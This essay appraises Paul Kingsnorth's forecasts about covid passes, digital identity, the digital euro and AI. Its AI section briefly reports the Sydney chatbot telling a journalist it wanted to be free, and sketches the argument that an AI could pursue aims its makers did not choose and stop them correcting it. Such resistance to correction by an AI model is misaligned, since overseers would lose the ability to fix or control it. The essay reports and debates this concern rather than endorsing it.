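Kingsnorth discussed covid in a talk at the UnHerd Club on 22 May 2023, sixteen months after setting the test. In the remarks that UnHerd (2023) reported, he neither withdrew the forecast nor mentioned that most of the controls had gone. He repeated that people had been discussing vaccine passports and global digital health IDs "long before Covid happened". He said the response was how a machine would deal with an illness, by shutting everybody down, monitoring them, giving them a digital ID and pushing objectors off the internet, "and it worked". If he meant that most people complied, he was right. But in January 2022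 he had expected the system to last, and when he spoke, the EU certificate was due to expire in less than six weeks.

### The World Health Organization's network

The technology behind the certificate did survive. On 5 June 2023 the WHO and the European Commission announced that the WHO would use it for a Global Digital Health Certification Network. Liam Sturgess, an independent journalist critical of vaccine passports, noted that the announcement came a month after the WHO had declared the emergency over. Kingsnorth deserves some credit, because in December 2021 he had described the WHO's work on common standards for health passes and expected it to lead to something permanent and global.

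The resulting network does much less than a passport. When a country issues a health record, it adds a digital signature, a code that only its own secret key can produce. Officials elsewhere check the signature against a matching public key, which the network shares between countries. The network does not hold anyone's medical records, and officials can check a record without reporting the check to a central database. It also does not oblige any country to demand a certificate. Some countries have long required travellers to prove they have been vaccinated against yellow fever, and the WHO's rules now allow digital proof as well as paper. Nobody needs a covid certificate to enter a shop or board a train.

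The infrastructure became global, but the requirement to show a pass disappeared. Kingsnorth mainly objected to the requirement, because it shut people out. Still, with the network in place, a government that wanted passes in a future pandemic could introduce them faster than it did in 2021.

### The European wallet and the digital euro

Kingsnorth expected health passes to merge with a digital identity wallet and a digital currency. The EU is building both, but neither grew out of the covid certificate. The wallet builds on a 2014 electronic identity law, and Commission president Ursula von der Leyen announced plans for a European digital identity in September 2020, before the certificate existed.

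A 2024 EU law gave member states until 24 December 2026 to offer a digital identity wallet, and most will miss the deadline. Only three of the 27 had done so by mid-September, according to Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026). Euronews' *EU Digital Identity Wallet* (2026) found that Italy, France and Finland were furthest ahead. Gatis Ozols, a senior Latvian official, said that practically no country would be on time, Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) reported on 2 December. The Commission was still working on the requirements for certifying the apps.

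Ozols said that using the wallet will be optional. The 2024 law supports his claim, because it forbids restricting access to jobs or services for people who do not have one. But banks and many other companies will have to accept the wallet from about the end of 2027 if a customer wants to use it.

Kingsnorth predicted that the wallet would be promised as voluntary but become necessary as the alternatives grew impractical, so the promise does not refute him. Something like this has already happened in Sweden, where banks launched an electronic identity called BankID in 2003. No law obliges anyone to have it, but more than 8 million people in a country of under 11 million now use it to pay, file taxes and see a doctor, and living without it is awkward. BankID went from a convenience to almost a requirement without a pandemic.

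The digital euro, an electronic form of cash from the European Central Bank (ECB), does not exist yet. Its stated purpose is to make the euro zone less reliant on American credit cards, BNN Bloomberg's *Digital euro clears key hurdle* (2026) reported in June, when the ECB won important backing in the European Parliament. In November lawmakers were still negotiating and aimed to finish by the end of the year. EconoTimes' *ECB Urges EU Lawmakers to Complete Euro Cash and Digital Euro Rules* (2026) noted that the same package includes rules on cash as legal tender. EconoTimes' *ECB Says Digital Euro Issuance in 2029 Depends on EU Law* (2026) reported that the ECB is preparing a pilot for 2027 and could issue the currency in 2029, but only if the law passes. Under the European Commission's original proposal, nobody would have to use the digital euro, but most shops that take cards would have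 to accept it.

Kingsnorth's idea of a merger has some basis here. The same proposal would let people use their identity wallet to open a digital euro account and approve payments. Ozols said the wallet will have nothing to do with money, which may be true at launch but not a few years later. But the proposal also bans programmable money, which the issuer could restrict to certain purchases, and neither project makes access depend on a person's health. Kingsnorth was right that officials would try to connect identity and currency, but the health pass he thought would bring them together has no part in it.

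### Britain's abandoned scheme

Britain has the clearest link between covid passes and a later identity scheme. As prime minister, Tony Blair tried to introduce identity cards in the 2000s, and a later government abolished them. In September 2020 he called for a digital version to help fight covid, according to the opinion piece *Just say no to digital ID*. According to spiked's *Labour's rush to digital ID reveals the idiocy of the technocrats* (2025), his institute then took the lead in arguing for vaccine passports, and its former technology lobbyist helped write a June 2025 paper in favour of digital ID. Both pieces oppose digital ID. Collings (2025), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, noted that British politicians had previously proposed similar schemes to control covid, limit immigration and fight terrorism.

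This supports Kingsnorth's suspicion that the people who wanted such a system were waiting for an opportunity to introduce it. It also counts against his forecast, because they did not get the system even though covid was such an opportunity.

Keir Starmer's government tried again in September 2025, this time to curb illegal migration. Starmer promised that by 2029 people would need a digital ID to prove their right to work, then backed away from that requirement. The government was still recruiting outside advisers on 10 June 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Business and civil society leaders brought together to help build digital ID* (2026). On 18 July a spokesperson for Andy Burnham, the incoming prime minister, said Burnham would scrap the scheme. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK's next PM scraps digital ID scheme* (2026) put the estimated cost at £1.8 billion over three years. Nearly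 3 million people had signed a petition against the scheme, and the new government promised to spend the savings on a tax cut to lower electricity bills, according to SC Media's *UK government scraps controversial digital ID card scheme* (2026).

Digital identity outlasted it. Employers must still check that new staff may work in Britain, and can do so digitally. In September 2026 pubs and shops in England and Wales began accepting digital ID as proof of age. Big Brother Watch (2026), a British civil liberties group, welcomed several ways to prove identity but wanted the government to ensure that digital ID did not become compulsory in practice, a worry close to Kingsnorth's own.

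### Whether he was wrong or early

Kingsnorth's critics can say that he misjudged what the controls depended on, and wrote as though the ordinary checks of a democracy no longer worked. He described a system that tightens like a ratchet "with no consent, no debate, and no right to opt out", but governments reversed it within months, once the passes had stopped doing much good and people had tired of them. Austria's government dropped its mandate because it could no longer legally justify the intrusion. In Britain, public opposition and a shortage of money helped end a scheme that ministers had announced less than a year before.

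His defenders can answer that he was early, and that he had good reason to distrust official assurances. The Spectator recalled that Britain's vaccines minister, Nadhim Zahawi, had ruled out an immunity passport, and that the health secretary, Matt Hancock, had said Britain was not a "papers-carrying country". The government was already paying companies to develop the technology, and passes followed. His defenders can also argue that covid was one of several sources of pressure for digital proof, and that the pressure has since come from others. British law has required pornography sites to check their users' ages since July 2025. Australia has barred under-16s from holding accounts on the main social media platforms since December 2025. The European Commission has designed an age-checking app that uses the same technical specifications as the identity wallet.

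This is a reasonable defence of his general outlook, but it gives up much of the forecast. Kingsnorth said that health passes would become permanent and then merge with the rest. If Europeans do need a digital wallet for daily life by 2035, because of age checks, migration rules and banking, he will have been right about the direction of society but not about how it got there. The result would also resemble the computer-directed society he had taken from Edward Abbey in 2012, so covid would have added little to his forecast except a deadline that proved wrong.

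## Artificial intelligence and how long the Machine's rule would last

Kingsnorth imagined a machine intelligence in his 2020 novel *Alexandria*, and since 2023 he has written and spoken at length about real artificial intelligence (AI). He has been more cautious about predicting dates than he was during the pandemic. He treats AI as the latest stage of the Machine and expects it to complete the system through which a few powerful people manage everyone else. He thinks AI may also become an independent power beyond its makers' control, which he describes in religious terms. He says it will cause mass unemployment and leave people unable to tell what is real. He still expects the Machine to fall eventually.

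Kingsnorth's fullest account of the Machine is *Against the Machine* (2025), a book he built from his Substack essays. Repp, in *Against the Machine by Paul Kingsnorth*, found that the book gives as much space to cars, smartphones and lawnmowers as to AI, though its title suggests a book about AI. Kingsnorth has said more about AI in a 2023 essay and in interviews since the book came out.

### Why people cannot go back

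Kingsnorth explains AI with the progress trap, an idea he had borrowed from Ronald Wright by 2012. He returned to it in June 2026 in *In Conversation with Paul Kingsnorth*, an interview with Cherwell, the Oxford student newspaper he once edited. He again used post-war farming as his example, and said farmers could not go back to gentler methods because they had millions more people to feed.

The larger population makes synthetic nitrogen hard to give up. Roughly half the people alive today depend on food grown with it, and many would starve if farmers suddenly stopped using it.

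Kingsnorth considers AI a perfect example of the trap. Yet he also told Cherwell that nobody seems to know what problem AI is meant to solve. These two statements do not fit together well. Fertiliser trapped people because it met a need, but they could easily drop a useless technology. His argument works better if AI is useful, because hospitals, armies and companies might then let go of the staff and skills they would need to work without it.

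### Who would run the system

In the third essay of *The Vaccine Moment*, Kingsnorth repeated his argument that a society in decline has to "micromanage, nudge and control" its citizens if it is to keep growing. He also forecast that brain implants connecting people to the web would arrive "sooner than we think". Neuralink first implanted its device in a person in January 2024, but its early patients were paralysed and used it to control a computer, which is far from the general merger of humans and machines that he had in mind.

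For the book he drew on Lewis Mumford, an American historian of technology. *The prophecies of Paul Kingsnorth* (Gray, 2025) quotes Mumford's prediction that a "dominant minority" would build a structure around the whole planet, "designed for automatic operation". Mumford thought some people would still be in charge, and Kingsnorth often agrees. He told Cherwell that Peter Thiel and Elon Musk run the world, and that the left and the right keep fighting while everyone moves towards technocracy, meaning rule through technical systems and those who run them. At the UnHerd Club in May 2023, however, he said that none of the people in charge seemed to know what they were doing.

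American politics in 2026 gives him some support. Donald Trump's plan for AI aimed to speed up the building of data centres and stop states from regulating the technology, according to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, a hostile account. This is close to the alliance of state and corporation that Kingsnorth describes, and blocking state regulation would remove one way for people to refuse the technology. But even Dispatches noted that Trump had begun to accept some regulation, including measures on child safety and electricity prices, because the public was unhappy.

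School officials in New York and Los Angeles, which have the two largest districts in the United States, by contrast restricted students' use of generative AI. The push to build data centres probably matters more, because a data centre may run for decades, while the restrictions do not cover the phones children use at home and officials can lift them at any time. Still, the restrictions are awkward for Kingsnorth's theory. He sees government and technology as parts of one Machine, but here public officials limited a product that some of the world's richest companies wanted schools to use.

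### A mind under construction

Kingsnorth's religious claim dates from 2023, when he asked in *Rage Against the Machine* what force lay behind the internet. He began with Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot that had told the journalist Kevin Roose it wanted to be free and alive. The transcript gave Kingsnorth the impression of "some being struggling to be born".

He then took an idea from the media theorist Marshall McLuhan, who held that every technology extends a human capacity, as a club extends the fist and a wheel the legs. McLuhan thought electronic media extended the nervous system, and that a simulation of consciousness would follow. Kingsnorth also cited the journalist Ezra Klein, who had found that many AI developers felt a responsibility to "usher" a new form of intelligence into the world. Kingsnorth asked who they were ushering in.

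In 1919 Rudolf Steiner, the Austrian founder of a spiritual movement called anthroposophy, predicted the arrival of Ahriman, a cold and calculating spirit of matter and technology. David Black, a computer scientist, proposed in 1986 that computers would give Ahriman a body. Kingsnorth rejected Steiner's theology but kept the image of computers as a body, writing that connected computers form "a body whose mind is in the process of developing". He used the same words in the book.

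In *Is artificial superintelligence the Antichrist?* (2025), Sayers reminded him of that passage on the day the book came out. Kingsnorth stood by it, but he would not say whether the mind was the Antichrist, a man, something demonic or something people could make. He doubted that people can create a mind. He called the idea an intuition and said he was not trying to prove anything. The Russell Moore Show's *Paul Kingsnorth on the Dark Powers Behind AI* (2025) described him as seeing AI "not as invention, but as invocation".

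Such an intuition can't be tested, and the reasons Kingsnorth gave for it are weak. He relied heavily on how developers talk. J. Robert Oppenheimer's quotation of Hindu scripture about the atomic bomb is evidence of his state of mind, not of the nature of the bomb. Sydney had learned from a vast amount of human writing, including stories about machines that long for freedom, and Roose had asked it to imagine having no rules.

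Some of the essay's figures are also doubtful. Kingsnorth wrote that billions of people were using chatbots daily, at a time when ChatGPT had roughly 100 million users. He reported that over half of those developing AI saw at least a 10% chance that it would lead to human extinction. The likely source is a 2022 survey question that only 162 researchers answered and that covered permanent loss of human power as well as extinction.

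There is a better argument for part of what Kingsnorth fears, and it doesn't depend on demons. An AI system might pursue aims that its makers did not choose, and become capable enough to stop them correcting it. Kingsnorth cites Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American AI researcher who believes this would kill everyone. Kingsnorth told Sayers that Yudkowsky wants to bomb the data centres of any country developing AI and destroy its electricity network. Yudkowsky actually proposed an international ban, with air strikes on data centres as a last resort to enforce it.

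Kingsnorth thought that bombing data centres would be a good idea if they were developing superhuman AI, but that somebody would build more. He said there is no central computer to hit with a pickaxe, so people can stop the system only by learning to see the world differently. In 2023, after thousands of people signed a letter asking for a pause in AI development, he had already written that no moratorium had resulted "and it never will". There has been no moratorium in the more than three years since.

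### Unemployment and "reality collapse"

In his most practical forecasts, Kingsnorth told Cherwell that AI would "create mass unemployment" and cause "a reality collapse where we don't know what's real". He gave no date for either, but he advised students to learn something practical and said his daughter was about to study bookbinding.

So far AI has changed some jobs without causing anything like the unemployment of the 1930s, when about a quarter of American workers had no job. The American unemployment rate was about 4.4% at the end of 2025, three years after ChatGPT appeared. The clearest early damage was among young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work.

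Employers and governments also have choices about how to use AI. The Financial Times columnist Sarah O'Connor made this point in *The real risk of AI*, an interview with Allen (2026), arguing that people still have control over how automation shapes their lives. Kingsnorth tends to write as though the technology itself determines the outcome.

His phrase "reality collapse" comes from Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, two technology critics whose 2023 presentation he used in his essay. They worried about systems that could imitate a person's voice from three seconds of audio. In January 2024, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received a phone call in which an undisclosed AI imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. Investigators traced the call to a political consultant, whom the Federal Communications Commission fined $6 million.

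The Indian novelist Arundhati Roy complained in October that readers can no longer trust their instincts about whether a person wrote something. In *Apocalypse Now and Then*, Roy (2026) described teachers who distrust their students' work and publishers who search new authors' writing for signs that a person didn't write it.

Music gives a more hopeful example. The streaming service Deezer said in November 2025 that it was receiving about 50,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day. It labels them and leaves them out of its recommendations, and they make up a very small share of what people stream. So even large numbers of fakes need not crowd out everything else if someone is able and willing to sort them. Kingsnorth is right that checking what is real now takes more work, but "collapse" is too strong a word when investigators and companies can still identify many of the fakes.

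### Why he expects the Machine to fall

Kingsnorth ended *The Vaccine Moment* on a hopeful note, writing that "control systems never last" and that the Machine would come down, though it might take "years, decades, centuries". He argued that the world and its people are too complicated for anyone to understand, so nobody can control them tightly enough to carry out a plan. He also called the Machine a product of human will rather than God's will, and invited readers who did not believe in God to think of the law of nature instead. He closed with a poem by D. H. Lawrence in which the machines triumph for only "one sad century".

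The argument about complexity is good, but it does not show that a tyranny would be short. Soviet planners never had the knowledge they needed to run an economy, yet their system lasted about seventy years. Kingsnorth told Sayers that Mumford saw the Egypt of the pharaohs as the first machine society. That society lasted, with interruptions, for nearly three thousand years.

AI also weakens the argument. If control fails because human rulers understand too little, a machine that understands far more might succeed. And if AI becomes a being with a will of its own, it is no longer just a product of human will. The more seriously a reader takes Kingsnorth's fear of a new mind, the less his 2021 reasons for hope apply. That leaves his faith in God and the physical limits he had stressed since his years as an environmentalist.

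He returned to those limits in *Can humanity survive the digital age?*, an interview with Johnson about the book. His "gut impulse" was that the Machine would collapse in on itself like the Tower of Babel. He doubted that an AI-powered economy could support everyone who needs work and meaning, and he noted that AI already uses a huge and growing amount of electricity. He also thought people could not survive the fakeness and overstimulation "for much longer".

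The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres of all kinds used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, and that their consumption would roughly double by 2030. Electricity demand on that scale is enough to strain local grids and add to emissions, but not enough to bring down a civilisation.

In the book itself, Kingsnorth does not expect any fall of the Machine to be final. The New Atlantis quoted him on centralised civilisations that grow into "megamachines" and, like Sauron, the dark lord in J. R. R. Tolkien's novels, "will always rise again". He had similarly told The American Conservative in 2020 that civilisations naturally rise and fall in cycles. Gray noted that such cycles fit awkwardly with Christianity, in which history has an end. He could not tell whether Kingsnorth expected his new world on Earth or in the hereafter. Kingsnorth had given Sayers both answers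 a few weeks earlier. He said that for a Christian everything gets sorted out after the Antichrist comes, and that the present ruin leaves people free to build human-scale cultures now.

Whether the Machine can fall depends on what it is, because a network of companies, governments and computers can break but a tendency within people will last as long as people do. Charles Carman, the reviewer in The New Atlantis, complained that Kingsnorth never clearly defines it, describing it variously as a tendency within people, a new god, capitalism and the city. Carman found some of the larger claims "too vague to call either correct or incorrect". Kingsnorth admitted to Cherwell that he finds the Machine hard to define in a sentence and said this was why he had written a 300-page book. He then described it as a "technological, cultural, political matrix" that has been building up for at least 300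 years, and people would notice if such a matrix fell.

### What a fall would cost

Gray had warned Kingsnorth in 2009 that tyrants flourish when societies break down. The population has grown since then, and he now writes that eight billion people depend on the Machine and that most would probably die without it. His example is Russia after the Bolshevik coup, when the empire split into nearly 30 states and about ten million people died, eight million of them from famine and disease. The winners then rebuilt industry by force. Gray expects a global collapse to follow the same course. Hungry city dwellers would plunder smallholdings like Kingsnorth's, militias would fight over land, and a tyranny would eventually bring the factories back.

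The American writer Andrew Perlot made a similar case, as Monbiot had in 2009. In *Against The Machine*, Perlot warned that billions would die if Kingsnorth got his way, and objected that Kingsnorth had "nothing to say about this". He also tried to work out which period Kingsnorth would return to. He ruled out the years after the arrival of social media, the internet, mass consumerism, fossil fuels and the Enlightenment, and settled on the Middle Ages.

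Kingsnorth has answered part of this. He told Sayers that every period of history had the usual human problems and that he did not want to romanticise any of them. When Weiss, in *How We Lost Ourselves to Technology*, asked how people could live a meaningful life now, he replied that there was "no five-point plan to save the world". His recommendations are modest. People should leave social media, decide which technologies they will refuse and spend more time with each other, and nobody would starve as a result.

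But Kingsnorth also forecasts a collapse, and he has still not said how many people might die in it or how anyone could reduce the number. Gray at least suggested that nuclear power and other advanced technology could feed people while returning much of the planet to wilderness. Kingsnorth would see this as one more step into the progress trap, and Gray himself doubted that the world would be peaceful enough to try it.

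### How long to wait

Kingsnorth has given few timescales for any of this:

| When | What he forecast | By when | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | Brain implants that connect people to the web | "sooner than we think" | Kingsnorth |
| December 2021 | The Machine comes down | Years, decades or centuries | Kingsnorth |
| 2023 | AI may be better than people at reading other minds | 2024 | Kingsnorth |
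| 2023 | No moratorium on AI development | Ever | Kingsnorth |
| September 2025 | Either the AI bubble bursts or the world enters "uncharted territory" | Within five years | Sayers |
| 2025 | People can no longer bear the fakeness and overstimulation | Not "much longer" | Johnson |
| June 2026 | Mass unemployment and reality collapse | No date | Cherwell |
| June 2026 | Technocracy and "the AI god" | No date | Cherwell |

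The 2023 essay also mentions the inventor Ray Kurzweil's predictions of human-level AI by 2029 and a merger of humans and machines in 2045.

Other people who fear AI have taken bigger risks with their reputations. *AI 2027*, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in 2025, describes events almost month by month. In *Is Peter Thiel the Antichrist?*, Woodhouse, who had interviewed Kingsnorth that summer, admired the forecasters for leaving themselves "no wiggle room".

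Mark Cocker raised this difficulty in The Spectator when he asked how long people must wait before judging prophecies like Kingsnorth's. A forecast with no deadline may well be correct but of little use. Suppose an industrial civilisation had a one in 200 chance of collapsing in any given year. Its chance of collapsing would be about 78% over three centuries, but only 5% over the next ten years. Someone who predicted its eventual fall would probably be right, but would probably be wrong to plan their life around it.

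The five-year test ends in September 2030, and Kingsnorth defined it loosely. He presented a burst bubble as the outcome in which everyone had "made a fuss about nothing". But investors lost fortunes on internet companies after 2000 while the internet kept spreading into almost every part of life. AI shares could also crash before 2030 without the technology becoming any less powerful.
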